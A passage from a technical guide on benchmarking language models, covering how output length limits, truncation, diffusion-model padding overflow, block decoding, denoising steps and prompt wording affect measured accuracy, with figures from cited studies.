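The benefit of reasoning also varied by benchmark. Althoubi had each model answer every problem eight times and measured the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right. For the smaller model, reasoning cut that share from 79.8 to 17.0 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only from 21.4 to 15.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Althoubi also cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which accuracy fell when they made a model keep reasoning past the point where it would normally have stopped.

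Reasoning also made wrong answers more likely to agree with each other. On MATH-500, the chance that two of the smaller model's wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38 to 51 percent, and Althoubi found an increase in all ten comparisons of this kind. Some evaluators ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. With reasoning on, this method is more likely to make a wrong answer look reliable.

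Dream's drop in the d1 setting is consistent with these results. Reasoning helps most when a model can't reach the answer directly, as with the long inputs that Altabaa and colleagues used, and Dream could gain less than two points on 4×4 Sudoku. The models also differ in training. Qwen3 and GPT-5 have dedicated reasoning modes, while Ye and colleagues describe Dream's instruction training as lightweight.

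The safest way to measure direct answers is to ask for only the answer, turn off the model's reasoning mode, and then check how many tokens it used. Neither of the first two steps is enough alone, because a model like GPT-5 can reason before it gives a short reply, and Qwen3 still explains its solution when its reasoning mode is off.

Running both tests is better still if the budget allows it. After ESPO, Dream scored 98.0 percent with direct answers and 71.8 percent with written reasoning. Both scores are needed to see that the model can solve the puzzles but often fails when it has to write out its reasoning.

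## Setting a length limit for models that write left to right

An evaluator who asks for written reasoning has to set a length limit high enough to fit it, because a low limit can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a length limit cutting off a correct solution. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, found the right approach within a few hundred tokens and then kept rechecking it. Near the end it wrote that 51 + 67 − 1 = 117 and began to state its answer, but the limit stopped it after the digits "11". The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and the scoring program marked the response wrong because it found no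 box. A version of the model that Zeng and colleagues had trained to reason more briefly solved the problem in 1,897 tokens.

A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer gets the same score as a wrong answer. An evaluator can tell the two apart only by logging why each response stopped.

### A formula for truncation

Let L be the limit. The accuracy at that limit is

Acc(L) = F(L)·a(L) + (1 − F(L))·t(L),

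where F is the share of responses that finish, a is the accuracy of those responses, and t is the share of cut-off responses that the scorer still marks correct. If 60 percent of responses finish, 90 percent of those are right, and 10 percent of the cut-off responses get credit, the accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 percent.

Dropping the cut-off responses and reporting a alone usually overstates the model's accuracy. Hard problems tend to need longer responses, so the responses that finish under a low limit come mostly from easy problems.

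The formula also gives an upper bound on the accuracy lost to truncation. Raising the limit doesn't change responses that had already finished, so it can raise accuracy by at most (1 − F)(1 − t), the share of responses that the limit cut off and the scorer marked wrong. If 1 percent of responses hit the limit, truncation lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks, first with a limit of 8,192 tokens and then with 2,048, and kept the other settings the same. Average accuracy fell from 62.4 to 31.9 percent, and 93.3 percent of responses hit the lower limit. Only 6.7 percent finished, so even if all of those were right, they could contribute only 6.7 points. The rest must have come from cut-off responses:

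t ≥ (0.319 − 0.067) / 0.933 = 0.27.

So the scorer accepted at least 27 percent of the cut-off responses. This calculation requires both figures to be averaged in the same way, which matters because the benchmarks range from 30 to 675 problems. The 31.9 percent is the plain mean of the four benchmark scores (10.0, 59.0, 32.5 and 26.2), but Zeng and colleagues don't state how they averaged the 93.3 percent. If they counted every problem equally, the matching accuracy is 39.0 percent and the share accepted is at least 35 percent, so the lower bound of 27 percent holds under both methods.

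The averaging question does not arise for the AIME results. The mean response length on its 30 problems was 2,048 tokens, so practically every response hit the limit, yet the model got three right.

The model probably reached an answer, boxed it and then kept checking until it hit the length limit. In one response that Zeng and colleagues print, a trained 8-billion-parameter model boxes an answer in its reasoning well before the final write-up. A scorer that accepts a box anywhere in the text would credit that answer.

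### What happens as the limit rises

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Only the length limit changed between runs.

| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Responses cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
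| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

Nearly all of the rise in accuracy comes between 128 and 512 tokens, where most of the model's solutions end. With a 256-token limit, 40.8 percent of responses finished, but accuracy was higher than that, so at least 18 percent of the cut-off responses must have received credit here too.

Verma also compared answers problem by problem. On 512 problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no correct answer wrong. On all 1,319 problems, the final answers at 1,024 and 4,096 tokens agreed 99.47 percent of the time. Of the seven answers that differed, one went from right to wrong at the longer limit and none went from wrong to right. Truncation probably doesn't explain all seven, since only about three responses had hit the 1,024-token limit in the earlier run. The rest may come from variation between runs, which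 can occur even at temperature zero.

A limit that suits one mode can be far too low for another. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model used all 256 on reasoning in every response and scored 8.4 percent.

*CleanScore* (2026) found a similar rise for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, from 71.0 percent at 320 tokens to 93.0 percent at 768. The share of cut-off responses fell from 29.8 percent to zero. But the program that extracted the answers changed between the runs. The original program looked for a phrase that the model used in only 8.8 percent of its responses, so some of the 22-point gain may come from extracting answers more accurately.

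A length limit can cut off most responses without lowering the score. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) let five models write up to 256 tokens and scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of each response. In one test, 248 of 348 responses by Gemma 4 26B-A4B ran past 40 tokens, but the model got 84 correct at every limit. The longer responses still had the wrong content or format when they ended.

A higher limit can also improve individual responses without changing a study's conclusion. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how reliably researchers can label training problems by difficulty. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated responses from 9.6 to 3.2 percent. Of the problems selected at either limit, 90 percent were selected at both. The overlap between two runs at the same limit was 88 percent, so changing the limit affected the selection no more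 than repeating the test did.

### One limit across several benchmarks

Althoubi gave eight models a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, fewer than 1 percent of each model's responses reached the limit. On AIME, the share ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 percent and was highest for the models that wrote out long reasoning. Olmo-3-Think-7B had the highest share on AIME, but pooling its responses over all five benchmarks would lower its share to less than 2 percent. Althoubi therefore recommends reporting the limit and the share of responses cut off for each benchmark separately.

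The share can vary just as much within a benchmark. Altabaa and colleagues found that between 3 and 25 percent of GPT-5's responses to binary addition ran out of tokens, depending on how the prompt laid out the numbers and the result. They counted these responses as wrong, and leaving them out raised the score by as much as 58 points at intermediate input sizes. Leaving out responses that count as wrong can raise accuracy by at most their share of all responses, so more than half of the responses must have run out of tokens at the size with the 58-point gain.

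A token limit that one model never reaches can cut off many of another's responses. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B hit a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 programming runs, while GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna never hit it in their 500 runs each. Only 35 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 runs contained no code, and many of the cut-off runs already held a complete solution. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens improved its score by just 3.2 points.

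Training can also change the share of responses that are cut off. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on its own tasks and tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning problems. At a limit of about 32,000 tokens, training reduced the share of truncated responses from 22.6 to 6.5 percent and the mean length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. A rise in accuracy after such training may partly reflect more finished responses, so the scores from before and after training should each be reported with the share of responses cut off.

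### Asking a model to write less

An evaluator can also shorten responses by asking for less reasoning. Some models have an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. Others accept a reasoning budget, which is the number of tokens the model should use before it answers. The evaluator can also write a budget into the prompt.

A hard limit stops the text wherever it is, but a model that responds to a budget or an effort setting can write a shorter solution and still finish it. In the formula, a hard limit lowers F, while a successful budget keeps F high and may lower a.

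Zeng and colleagues used two methods to train Qwen3-4B to reason more briefly. The trained versions averaged 1,886 and 2,026 tokens and scored 61.0 and 62.3 percent. The original model, stopped at 2,048 tokens, averaged 2,018 and scored 31.9 percent. The average lengths were similar, but the trained versions had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so they could still exceed 2,048 on hard problems.

A length limit stated in the prompt may have little effect. By default, Zeng and colleagues told the commercial models to think for at most 2,048 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1,907 tokens on AIME, while Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 9,361. Anyone who sets a limit this way should report how many tokens each model used.

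A model can score lower with a hard limit on its reasoning than with no reasoning at all. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of that number. At the 50 percent limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17 percent on AIME problems with ordinary written reasoning and 53 percent when told to answer directly. At the 30 percent limit, the scores were 7 and 47 percent.

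Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. A simpler explanation is truncation, since a response that needs its usual length won't reach an answer in half that length, while a direct answer may still fit. They don't report how many responses hit the limit, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also set each limit as a share of the usual length for that kind of response, so direct answers and written reasoning had different token limits.

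One way to test their explanation is to stop the reasoning at the limit and give the model a few extra tokens for a final answer. If the model still did worse than with no reasoning, the unfinished text would probably be misleading it. The effect varies by model. Grok 4.1 scored 83 percent with only 10 percent of its usual tokens, and Su and colleagues don't explain why.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

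The best-known argument about output limits began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 need 1,023.

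Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero on larger ones. As the puzzles approached and passed the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the AI model Claude Opus listed as co-author. He argued that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more tokens than the models could write, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were shortening the list of moves for this reason. He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat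 that holds three. He reported that models could write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors, but the point about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

The token limit can explain only some of the failures. The limit in the Apple study was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, a full Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10,000 tokens for 10 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13, so a complete list of moves for 13 disks could not fit. But accuracy had already fallen to about zero at 10 disks, where the whole list would have fit several times over.

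Some models shortened their own lists, which complicates this calculation. They would have failed without reaching the limit, so their failures would not have appeared in a log of cut-off responses. Evaluators also need to read some of the failed responses.

A longer list of moves also gives a model more chances to make an error. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes 97 percent of 5-disk puzzles, 36 percent of 10-disk puzzles and 2 percent of 12-disk puzzles. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply even if the model is equally reliable at every step. This weakens the claim that reasoning suddenly collapses, although a solver that can't carry out a long procedure is still less useful.

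Later tests addressed both objections. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single response had to be very long. The models still struggled at around eight disks, which the output limit can't explain. When the River Crossing test included only puzzles that have solutions, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

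*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., November 2025) reports an error-free solution to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. The researchers supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call, and used voting among several responses to catch mistakes. The result shows that models can carry out a very long solution when the work is divided up, but not that a model would devise and complete such a solution in one response.

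As of 2026, the objection about unsolvable puzzles still stands. The output limit explains the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles but not where the decline began. People still disagree about whether failing to carry out a long procedure in one response counts as a failure of reasoning. The original results come from early 2025 models, so they can't show where current models would fail. New tests could measure the effect of the output limit by scoring each model with and without the responses that ran out of tokens, as Altabaa and colleagues did with GPT-5.

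### Choosing a limit and reporting it

Verma recommends choosing the limit on a sample of problems set aside for the purpose. The procedure is:

1. Run the model at several limits, for example doubling from 512 tokens upward.
2. At each limit, record the accuracy, the share of responses cut off, and the median and longest typical lengths.
3. Choose the lowest limit at which accuracy has stopped rising, within a tolerance decided in advance, and almost no responses are cut off.
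4. Confirm the choice on other problems, and repeat the procedure if the model, prompt, benchmark or reasoning mode changes.

For Verma's GSM8K test, this gives 1,024 tokens, or 512 if a loss of about one point is acceptable.

An evaluator can do the first step with less compute by generating one long response per problem and scoring it as if it had stopped at each shorter limit, as *Positions Are Not Facts* did. This works because the limit normally doesn't affect what an autoregressive model writes before reaching it. It also avoids the random differences that come from generating new responses for each limit. The method doesn't work if the prompt states the token limit, or for a diffusion model with a fixed length.

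Sometimes accuracy is still rising at the highest limit the evaluator can run. The measured accuracy and the formula's ceiling then give a range for accuracy without a limit. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 72.2 percent on AIME, and 9.2 percent of its responses hit the limit. With unlimited tokens, the same responses would score at most 81.4 percent. Publishing the accuracy, the limit and the share of responses cut off lets readers calculate this range.

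A tight limit is legitimate when cost or speed is part of the question. A company whose budget allows 2,048 tokens per request needs to know how many problems a model solves within that limit, and a model still reasoning at that point has failed for the company's purposes. The result should then be reported as "accuracy at 2,048 tokens", and all the models compared should have the same limit.

Comparing costs requires the number of tokens actually used and their price, because the limit alone doesn't determine the cost. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the mean response grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most responses ended on their own.

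Zeng and colleagues' comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why both the token limit and the average number of tokens used matter. Their trained Qwen3-8B scored 62.7 percent with an average of 1,476 tokens, while Gemini scored 54.4 percent with 1,586. But Qwen could use up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, and Gemini had been told to think for at most 2,048. When Zeng and colleagues gave Gemini 8,192 tokens, it scored 88.0 percent with an average of 2,581, and its AIME score rose from 10 to 80 percent. They therefore present their small models as cheaper than Gemini, not more accurate, and estimate that a million output tokens cost $0.10 with Qwen3-4B and $12 with Gemini.

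## Setting the length for diffusion language models

Setting the generation length higher than needed can greatly reduce the accuracy of a diffusion model that fills a fixed number of positions, though it does not hurt an autoregressive model. In *Rainbow Padding*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct at increasing lengths on two benchmarks. Its accuracy dropped substantially at 512 positions and collapsed at 1,024, while its responses became shorter.

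One test problem asks for the positive difference between 120 percent of 30 and 130 percent of 20. With 128 positions, LLaDA calculated 36 and 26 and answered 10. With 1,024 positions, it wrote "4" followed only by end-of-sequence tokens.

### Why more space can produce less text

The cause is how developers train these models to follow instructions. Training responses differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones to a common length. Autoregressive models can ignore the padding because they stop at the first end-of-sequence token. A diffusion model has to fill every position, so it must learn to predict the padding too. Developers trained LLaDA and Dream on responses padded with end-of-sequence tokens, so in these models the token can mark either the end of the response or an unused position.

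Suppose four training responses have 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and the software pads each to 1,024. At position 300, three of the four hold an end-of-sequence token. From position 401 onward, all four do. Before any text is in place, the model's prediction for a position roughly follows these shares:

P(position i holds an end-of-sequence token) ≈ share of training responses shorter than i.

Near the end of a long row, the probability of an end-of-sequence token is almost 1. The first positions are much less certain, because a response can begin in many ways. Decoding by confidence fills the most certain positions first, so it starts at the end of the row. Each end-of-sequence token there makes another one more likely in the positions before it, and Kim and colleagues found a sharp increase even ten positions earlier. The run of end-of-sequence tokens grows backward until little room remains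 for an answer. Kim and colleagues call this end-of-sequence overflow.

### Testing the explanation by changing the padding

To test this account, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each base model, LLaDA and Dream, on 500,000 examples and varied only the padding. One version learned from standard padding and the other from what they named Rainbow Padding, in which a single end-of-sequence token marks the end of each response and a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens fills the rest. This spreads the probability over several tokens, and at the first denoising step no padding token had a probability above 0.2.

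The table shows LLaDA's accuracy in percent with 1,024 positions, with the average number of tokens before the first end-of-sequence token in brackets. MATH contains competition math problems, and HumanEval contains programming exercises. With one block, the model could fill any position at any time, but with more, it had to finish each block before starting the next.

| Padding in training | Blocks | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
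|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.9 (1.4) | 40.2 (10.6) | 20.7 (13.7) |
| Standard | 4 | 4.8 (81.4) | 42.4 (10.3) | 24.4 (19.3) |
| Standard | 16 | 25.7 (305.4) | 76.5 (119.4) | 41.5 (100.8) |
| Rainbow | 1 | 34.3 (285.7) | 79.6 (115.7) | 40.2 (129.3) |
| Rainbow | 16 | 34.3 (284.4) | 78.0 (115.8) | 39.6 (130.7) |

With standard padding and one block, the model wrote almost nothing on MATH. The new padding restored normal-length responses, and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 34.3 percent. The MATH and GSM8K tests used random samples of just over 100 problems, so each problem is worth nearly a percentage point. A difference of 33 points is too large to be due to chance, but some of the difference between 25.7 and 34.3 could be.

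On GSM8K, the model with standard padding scored 40.2 percent, and its responses were about eleven tokens long. That leaves almost no room for working, so most responses were probably just the answer. Overflow had therefore made the benchmark close to a test of answering directly, without written reasoning.

Replacing the end-of-sequence padding with one separate padding token didn't solve the problem. LLaDA scored 21.9 percent on MATH and 15.9 percent on GSM8K with that single token, compared with 34.3 and 79.6 percent with seven different padding tokens. This supports the idea that the harm comes from one token being nearly certain at the end of the sequence, whichever token it is.

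Dream had the same problem. With standard padding and 1,024 positions, it scored 0.0 percent on MATH and 9.1 percent on GSM8K. The new padding raised those scores to 34.3 and 77.3 percent. It kept Dream from ending too early, but Dream still did not learn where to end, since its MATH responses averaged 942 tokens with 1,024 positions and 470 with 512.

Extra training can also repair the released models. LLaDA-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.0 to 72.7 percent after about six hours of training on two GPUs. But the training produces a different model, so anyone measuring the released one has to deal with overflow through the decoding settings.

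### Decoding in blocks

The usual workaround is block-wise decoding, which LLaDA's developers adopted. The software divides the row into equal blocks and keeps later blocks masked until the model has filled the earlier ones. Within a block, the model can still fill positions in any order. The model fills the end of the row last, so a run of end-of-sequence tokens can't start there and spread backward.

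The block size has to suit the length of the response. Using four blocks of 256 positions hardly helped on GSM8K, probably because a normal response needs only about 115 tokens. The whole response fits in the first block, leaving unused positions at the end where overflow can start. With 16 blocks of 64 positions, a normal response runs past the first block, and the model recovered almost all of its accuracy.

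Kim and colleagues object that block-wise decoding removes much of the freedom that makes diffusion models good at planning. It also differs from training, where any position can be masked. Researchers choose different numbers of blocks for different benchmarks without a clear rule, so block size is another setting that can change the score.

Losing the freedom to generate tokens in any order matters most when the best order runs across blocks. In Trainin and colleagues' path-finding task, the model learned to work backward from the end of the path, which it couldn't do if the path covered several blocks. A direct answer to a 4×4 Sudoku takes about 19 tokens and fits in one 32-token block, so the model can still fill the cells in any order.

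Another workaround is to lower the probability of the end-of-sequence token during decoding, as in LLaDA 1.5. The model may then fail to stop. In one example from Kim and colleagues, LLaDA solved a problem about the direction of a line, then generated a new problem about a function and solved it repeatedly until the output filled the set length. A scoring program that reads the last answer would grade the answer to the wrong problem.

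### Whether overflow explains the falling Sudoku scores

Both Zhao et al. and Ou et al. found that LLaDA's Sudoku score fell as the generation length rose from 128 to 512 tokens. The evidence is against overflow as the explanation.

Zhao and colleagues counted the tokens in each response, excluding padding and end-of-sequence tokens. On Sudoku, the average grew with the generation length for all four versions of LLaDA they tested, whereas overflow would have made the responses shorter. Some responses could still have stopped early, but probably not many. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, responses averaged 448 tokens at a generation length of 512, so at most one in eight could have been empty.

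The decoding method also makes overflow unlikely. Both groups had LLaDA decode in blocks of 32 tokens, half the size of the smallest blocks in the padding experiment. Zhao and colleagues also found that decoding in blocks was only slightly better than filling positions in any order. If overflow had been severe in their tests, blocks should have made a large difference.

They suggest instead that the tasks probably require more searching than LLaDA can do. This remark comes right after their Countdown results, so they may not have meant it to apply to Sudoku. It fits Countdown better, because finding the right combination of numbers usually takes trial and error, while the 4×4 puzzle printed with the d1 prompt can be solved without guessing. Lack of ability also can't be the whole explanation, because even after ESPO training, when LLaDA could solve most of the puzzles, its score still fell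 from 92.7 to 80.5 percent.

Longer responses may score lower because they contain more mistakes. In block-wise decoding, a wrong digit in an early block stays there, and the model builds on it. Ou and colleagues found that untrained LLaDA scored 24.8 percent with four blocks and 6.0 percent with 16. If every block had the same chance of being free of serious errors, the four-block score would put that chance at about 71 percent, since 0.71⁴ is about 0.25. The score with 16 blocks would then be about 0.4 percent. The actual score was higher, so some of the extra text must be fairly harmless.

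The extra text may be the same reasoning in more words. Zhao and colleagues print two LLaDA responses to a GSM8K question about rows of stars on a flag, both of which reach the right answer, 8. At 128 tokens, the model does the calculation in one paragraph. At 512, it uses the same reasoning but first lists the four steps it will take and then goes through each one.

It's also possible that LLaDA does better at 128 tokens because a short response is closer to a direct answer. This is plausible because LLaDA's base version scored much higher on direct answers. On GSM8K, where intermediate results are useful, LLaDA's accuracy rose from 68.7 to 78.2 percent over the same three lengths.

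None of these explanations has been tested directly. An evaluator could first check the saved responses to see where the first wrong digit appears and whether the model writes a correct grid and then changes it. They could then run the same puzzles at all three generation lengths with a prompt that asks for only the answer, to see whether a longer generation length lowers accuracy even without the extra text.

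Overflow is a more serious possibility for Dream. Ou and colleagues let Dream fill positions anywhere in the row, without blocks, and its Sudoku scores were low at all three lengths. When Kim and colleagues ran the released Dream model in a similar way with 1,024 positions, it wrote an average of 1.8 tokens on MATH and solved none of the problems.

However, Dream scored 48.0 percent on MATH at 512 tokens in tests by Ou and colleagues, which also didn't use blocks. Its best Sudoku score in the d1 setting came at the longest length, where overflow should be worst. The two groups used different prompts and slightly different rules for choosing which position to fill, and either difference could have affected the scores. Ou and colleagues don't report the lengths of Dream's Sudoku responses, which would show whether part of the gap between 98.1 and 8.5 percent came from responses that ended before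 the model had written an answer.

### The effect of length depends on the request to reason

*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) varies the generation length and the request for reasoning together. Its five GSM8K prompts have the same task and the same rules for the final line. The first doesn't ask for reasoning, the second adds "Let's think step by step", and the other three give more detailed instructions to reason.

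With all five prompts, accuracy rose when the length increased from 64 to 128 tokens, probably because 64 was too short for the working. Beyond 128, accuracy kept rising if the prompt included a request to reason, and levelled off after 512. It fell if the prompt had no such request, and the model tended to skip the working and give only the final answer.

The same change in length can raise or lower the score, depending on one sentence in the prompt. Long rows lower the score with the first prompt and raise it with the others, so testing only some of these prompts could lead to the wrong general conclusion about how length affects diffusion models.

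The skipped steps resemble overflow, but Zhang and colleagues decoded in blocks of 32 by default, so the model couldn't have filled the end of the row first. They suggest that the length no longer matched what the task needed. Block-wise decoding may not remove every effect of length, because the masked positions in later blocks are still part of the model's input, and the size of the row can affect the output before the model can write there.

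The d1 prompt asks for a step-by-step solution, which makes it more like the four prompts that request reasoning. As one would expect from such a prompt, LLaDA's Sudoku responses were long. Asking for reasoning kept responses long on both GSM8K and Sudoku, but more space improved accuracy with those four prompts on GSM8K and lowered LLaDA's accuracy on Sudoku.

The short prompt from the Dream setting is more like the first GSM8K prompt. With 256 positions, it might lead Dream to output only the answer, which lowers accuracy on GSM8K but gives Dream its best results on 4×4 Sudoku. If Dream does this, most of the 256 positions should hold end-of-sequence tokens, which would reduce accuracy only if they spread into the grid.

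### Length, denoising steps and computation

A longer response usually takes more denoising steps, so a test that varies length often varies computation too. Two simple options are to fix the number of tokens per step, as Zhao and colleagues and Ou and colleagues did for Sudoku, and to fix the total number of steps.

| Generation length | Steps at two tokens per step | Tokens per step with 128 steps |
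|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 1 |
| 256 | 128 | 2 |
| 512 | 256 | 4 |

Under the first rule, the cost rises faster than the length, because there are more steps and each one processes a longer row. Ou and colleagues estimate the cost of one step as 2ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the sequence. With K steps, the total is

cost ≈ 2 · N · D · K.

With a prompt of 400 tokens, D is 528 at a generation length of 128 and 912 at a length of 512. The step counts are 64 and 256, so the longer response takes about seven times as much computation. LLaDA's Sudoku score fell at the longer length despite the extra computation.

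Under the second rule, the model has to fill more positions per step as the length grows. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K at a fixed length of 128 tokens. Averaged over eight nearly identical prompts, accuracy was 77.6 percent with one token per step, 74.3 percent with two and 66.0 percent with four. If an evaluator raised the length from 128 to 512 tokens but kept 128 steps, a similar loss could hide any benefit of the extra length.

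The number of steps doesn't fully describe the decoding, because some software fills every position whose confidence is above a threshold, and the number of tokens then varies from step to step. With a threshold of 0.8, LLaDA used 36 steps on average and scored 76.9 percent. With the same prompt wording and exactly four tokens per step, it used 32 steps and scored 65.6 percent. The fixed number forces the model to accept uncertain tokens when it is confident about fewer than four positions.

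Extra steps also have diminishing returns on this benchmark, where most of the benefit came within the first few dozen. With that prompt, a threshold of 0.9 took 45 steps and gave 78.0 percent accuracy, while filling one token at a time took 128 steps and gave 77.4 percent. Sudoku may need more steps because its digits depend on each other more strictly.

The d1 setting decoded two tokens per step, and the Dream setting may have decoded one. On GSM8K, that difference changed accuracy by about three points. The effect would have to be far larger on Sudoku to explain much of the 89.6-point gap. A Sudoku test with one token per step and the d1 prompt would show whether it is.

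Bertolani and colleagues argue that published results for diffusion models are hard to compare because researchers rarely control the number of steps in the same way. A gain that seems to come from a better model may come from using more steps. For models that generate in blocks, the block size and the schedule for filling each block also vary between studies.

### Choosing a length

Each length needs its own run because the whole response may change with the length. For written reasoning, a sensible set of lengths starts just above that of a short complete solution and doubles from there, while the prompt, the block size in tokens and the number of tokens per step stay constant. If accuracy changes, a second run with a different number of steps can show whether the amount of computation caused the change.

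For each length, the evaluator should record the average number of tokens before the first end-of-sequence token and the share of responses with no answer. With these figures, the evaluator can distinguish problems that produce the same accuracy. If responses get shorter as the row gets longer, overflow or skipped reasoning is likely. If responses fill the row and contain no answer, the row is too short or the model isn't stopping. If they are long and complete but wrong, as LLaDA's on Sudoku may be, the cause is none of these.

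For direct answers, the safest choice is a row only slightly longer than the answer, like the 24 positions in the Dream setting. The row's length also indicates roughly how long the answer should be, which is information an autoregressive model doesn't get from its limit. This advantage is small when every answer has the same known length, as in Sudoku, but it could be larger on a task where the length reveals part of the answer.

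A result at one length may not hold at another. In the Sudoku results of Ou and colleagues, LLaDA trained with diffu-GRPO was ahead of LLaDA trained with wd1 at 256 tokens but behind it at 512. A chart of results at a single length can't show such a change. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a chart of this kind, at 256 tokens, to compare their training method with earlier ones in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*.

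### Models that don't need a fixed length

Several research groups have tried to let diffusion models change the output length during generation, and Kim and colleagues describe some of the methods from 2025. DreamOn gives the model special tokens for adding or deleting positions. Another method trains an extra network to predict how many tokens to insert. A third needs no training and adds positions when the model's confidence in the end-of-sequence token is low.

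These methods don't correct the inflated probability from padding. This could especially affect the third method, since a model that assigns too high a probability to ending may seem to have enough space when it doesn't.

Block-wise decoding in LLaDA starts with the full row of masked positions and controls only the order in which they are filled. Block diffusion, now the mainstream approach, does not have a long row of masked positions after the text, so overflow cannot spread from a distant end.

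With such a model, the generation length is again an upper limit, and an evaluator can check for truncation as with an autoregressive model. The evaluator still has to choose the block size and the number of denoising steps. Padding could also still cause problems in a large final block, as it did for LLaDA when a whole GSM8K response fit in one block of 256 tokens.

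## Writing the prompt and laying out the puzzle

"Prompt format" covers the wording of the instruction, the solved examples and the layout of the data, and each can change a score.

The prompt's wording largely controls how much a model writes before it answers. "Show your work" usually gets a model to write out its reasoning, and "output only the solution" should prevent this, though models don't always comply. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) includes a 9×9 Sudoku prompt that tells the model to output only the solved puzzle. The model tried to build the grid in its reasoning channel, made errors and never gave a final answer. After further training, it output only the correct grid.

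Solved examples in the prompt, as in the Dream setting, show the model what a reply should look like. The puzzle's layout affects how the tokenizer splits it and how many tokens lie between two cells in the same column.

### The same request in eight wordings

Zhang and colleagues worded the same GSM8K prompt in eight ways and tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on each with a generation length of 128. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent with one token per step, then its accuracy and average number of steps when the software filled every position whose confidence was above 0.9.

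| Prompt | One token per step | Confidence rule | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with detailed rules for the last line | 77.41 | 78.01 | 45 |
| Problem first, then a short instruction | 76.04 | 76.27 | 47 |
| Expert answering a student | 72.02 | 71.80 | 55 |
| "Think step by step" | 71.27 | 70.74 | 46 |
| No request for working | 72.33 | 72.48 | 46 |
| Formal request for systematic analysis | 73.16 | 73.31 | 51 |
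| Casual request for help | 68.16 | 67.85 | 57 |
| "Show your work", with a warning about the last line | 78.47 | 78.47 | 48 |

Under the confidence rule, the casual prompt took more steps than the prompt with the warning but scored 10.6 points lower. With a looser threshold of 0.6, the prompt with the warning still scored 74.0 percent in 25 steps, while the casual one scored 68.16 percent in 128.

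Zhang and colleagues also note that published GSM8K scores for this model differ by up to 9 points between studies that used the same decoding method and generation settings. Different prompts could explain a gap that large.

The eight prompts differ in what they ask for. The two with the highest scores give the most detailed rules for the last line, and one of the others doesn't ask for any working. Reply length may also affect the scores, because a friendly request for an explanation could produce a reply that doesn't fit in 128 positions. The casual prompt and the one about a student took the most steps, possibly because their replies were longer. But "think step by step" scored 71 percent in only 46 steps, so length probably doesn't explain all the differences in score. Running all eight prompts at 512 positions would help to show how much length matters.

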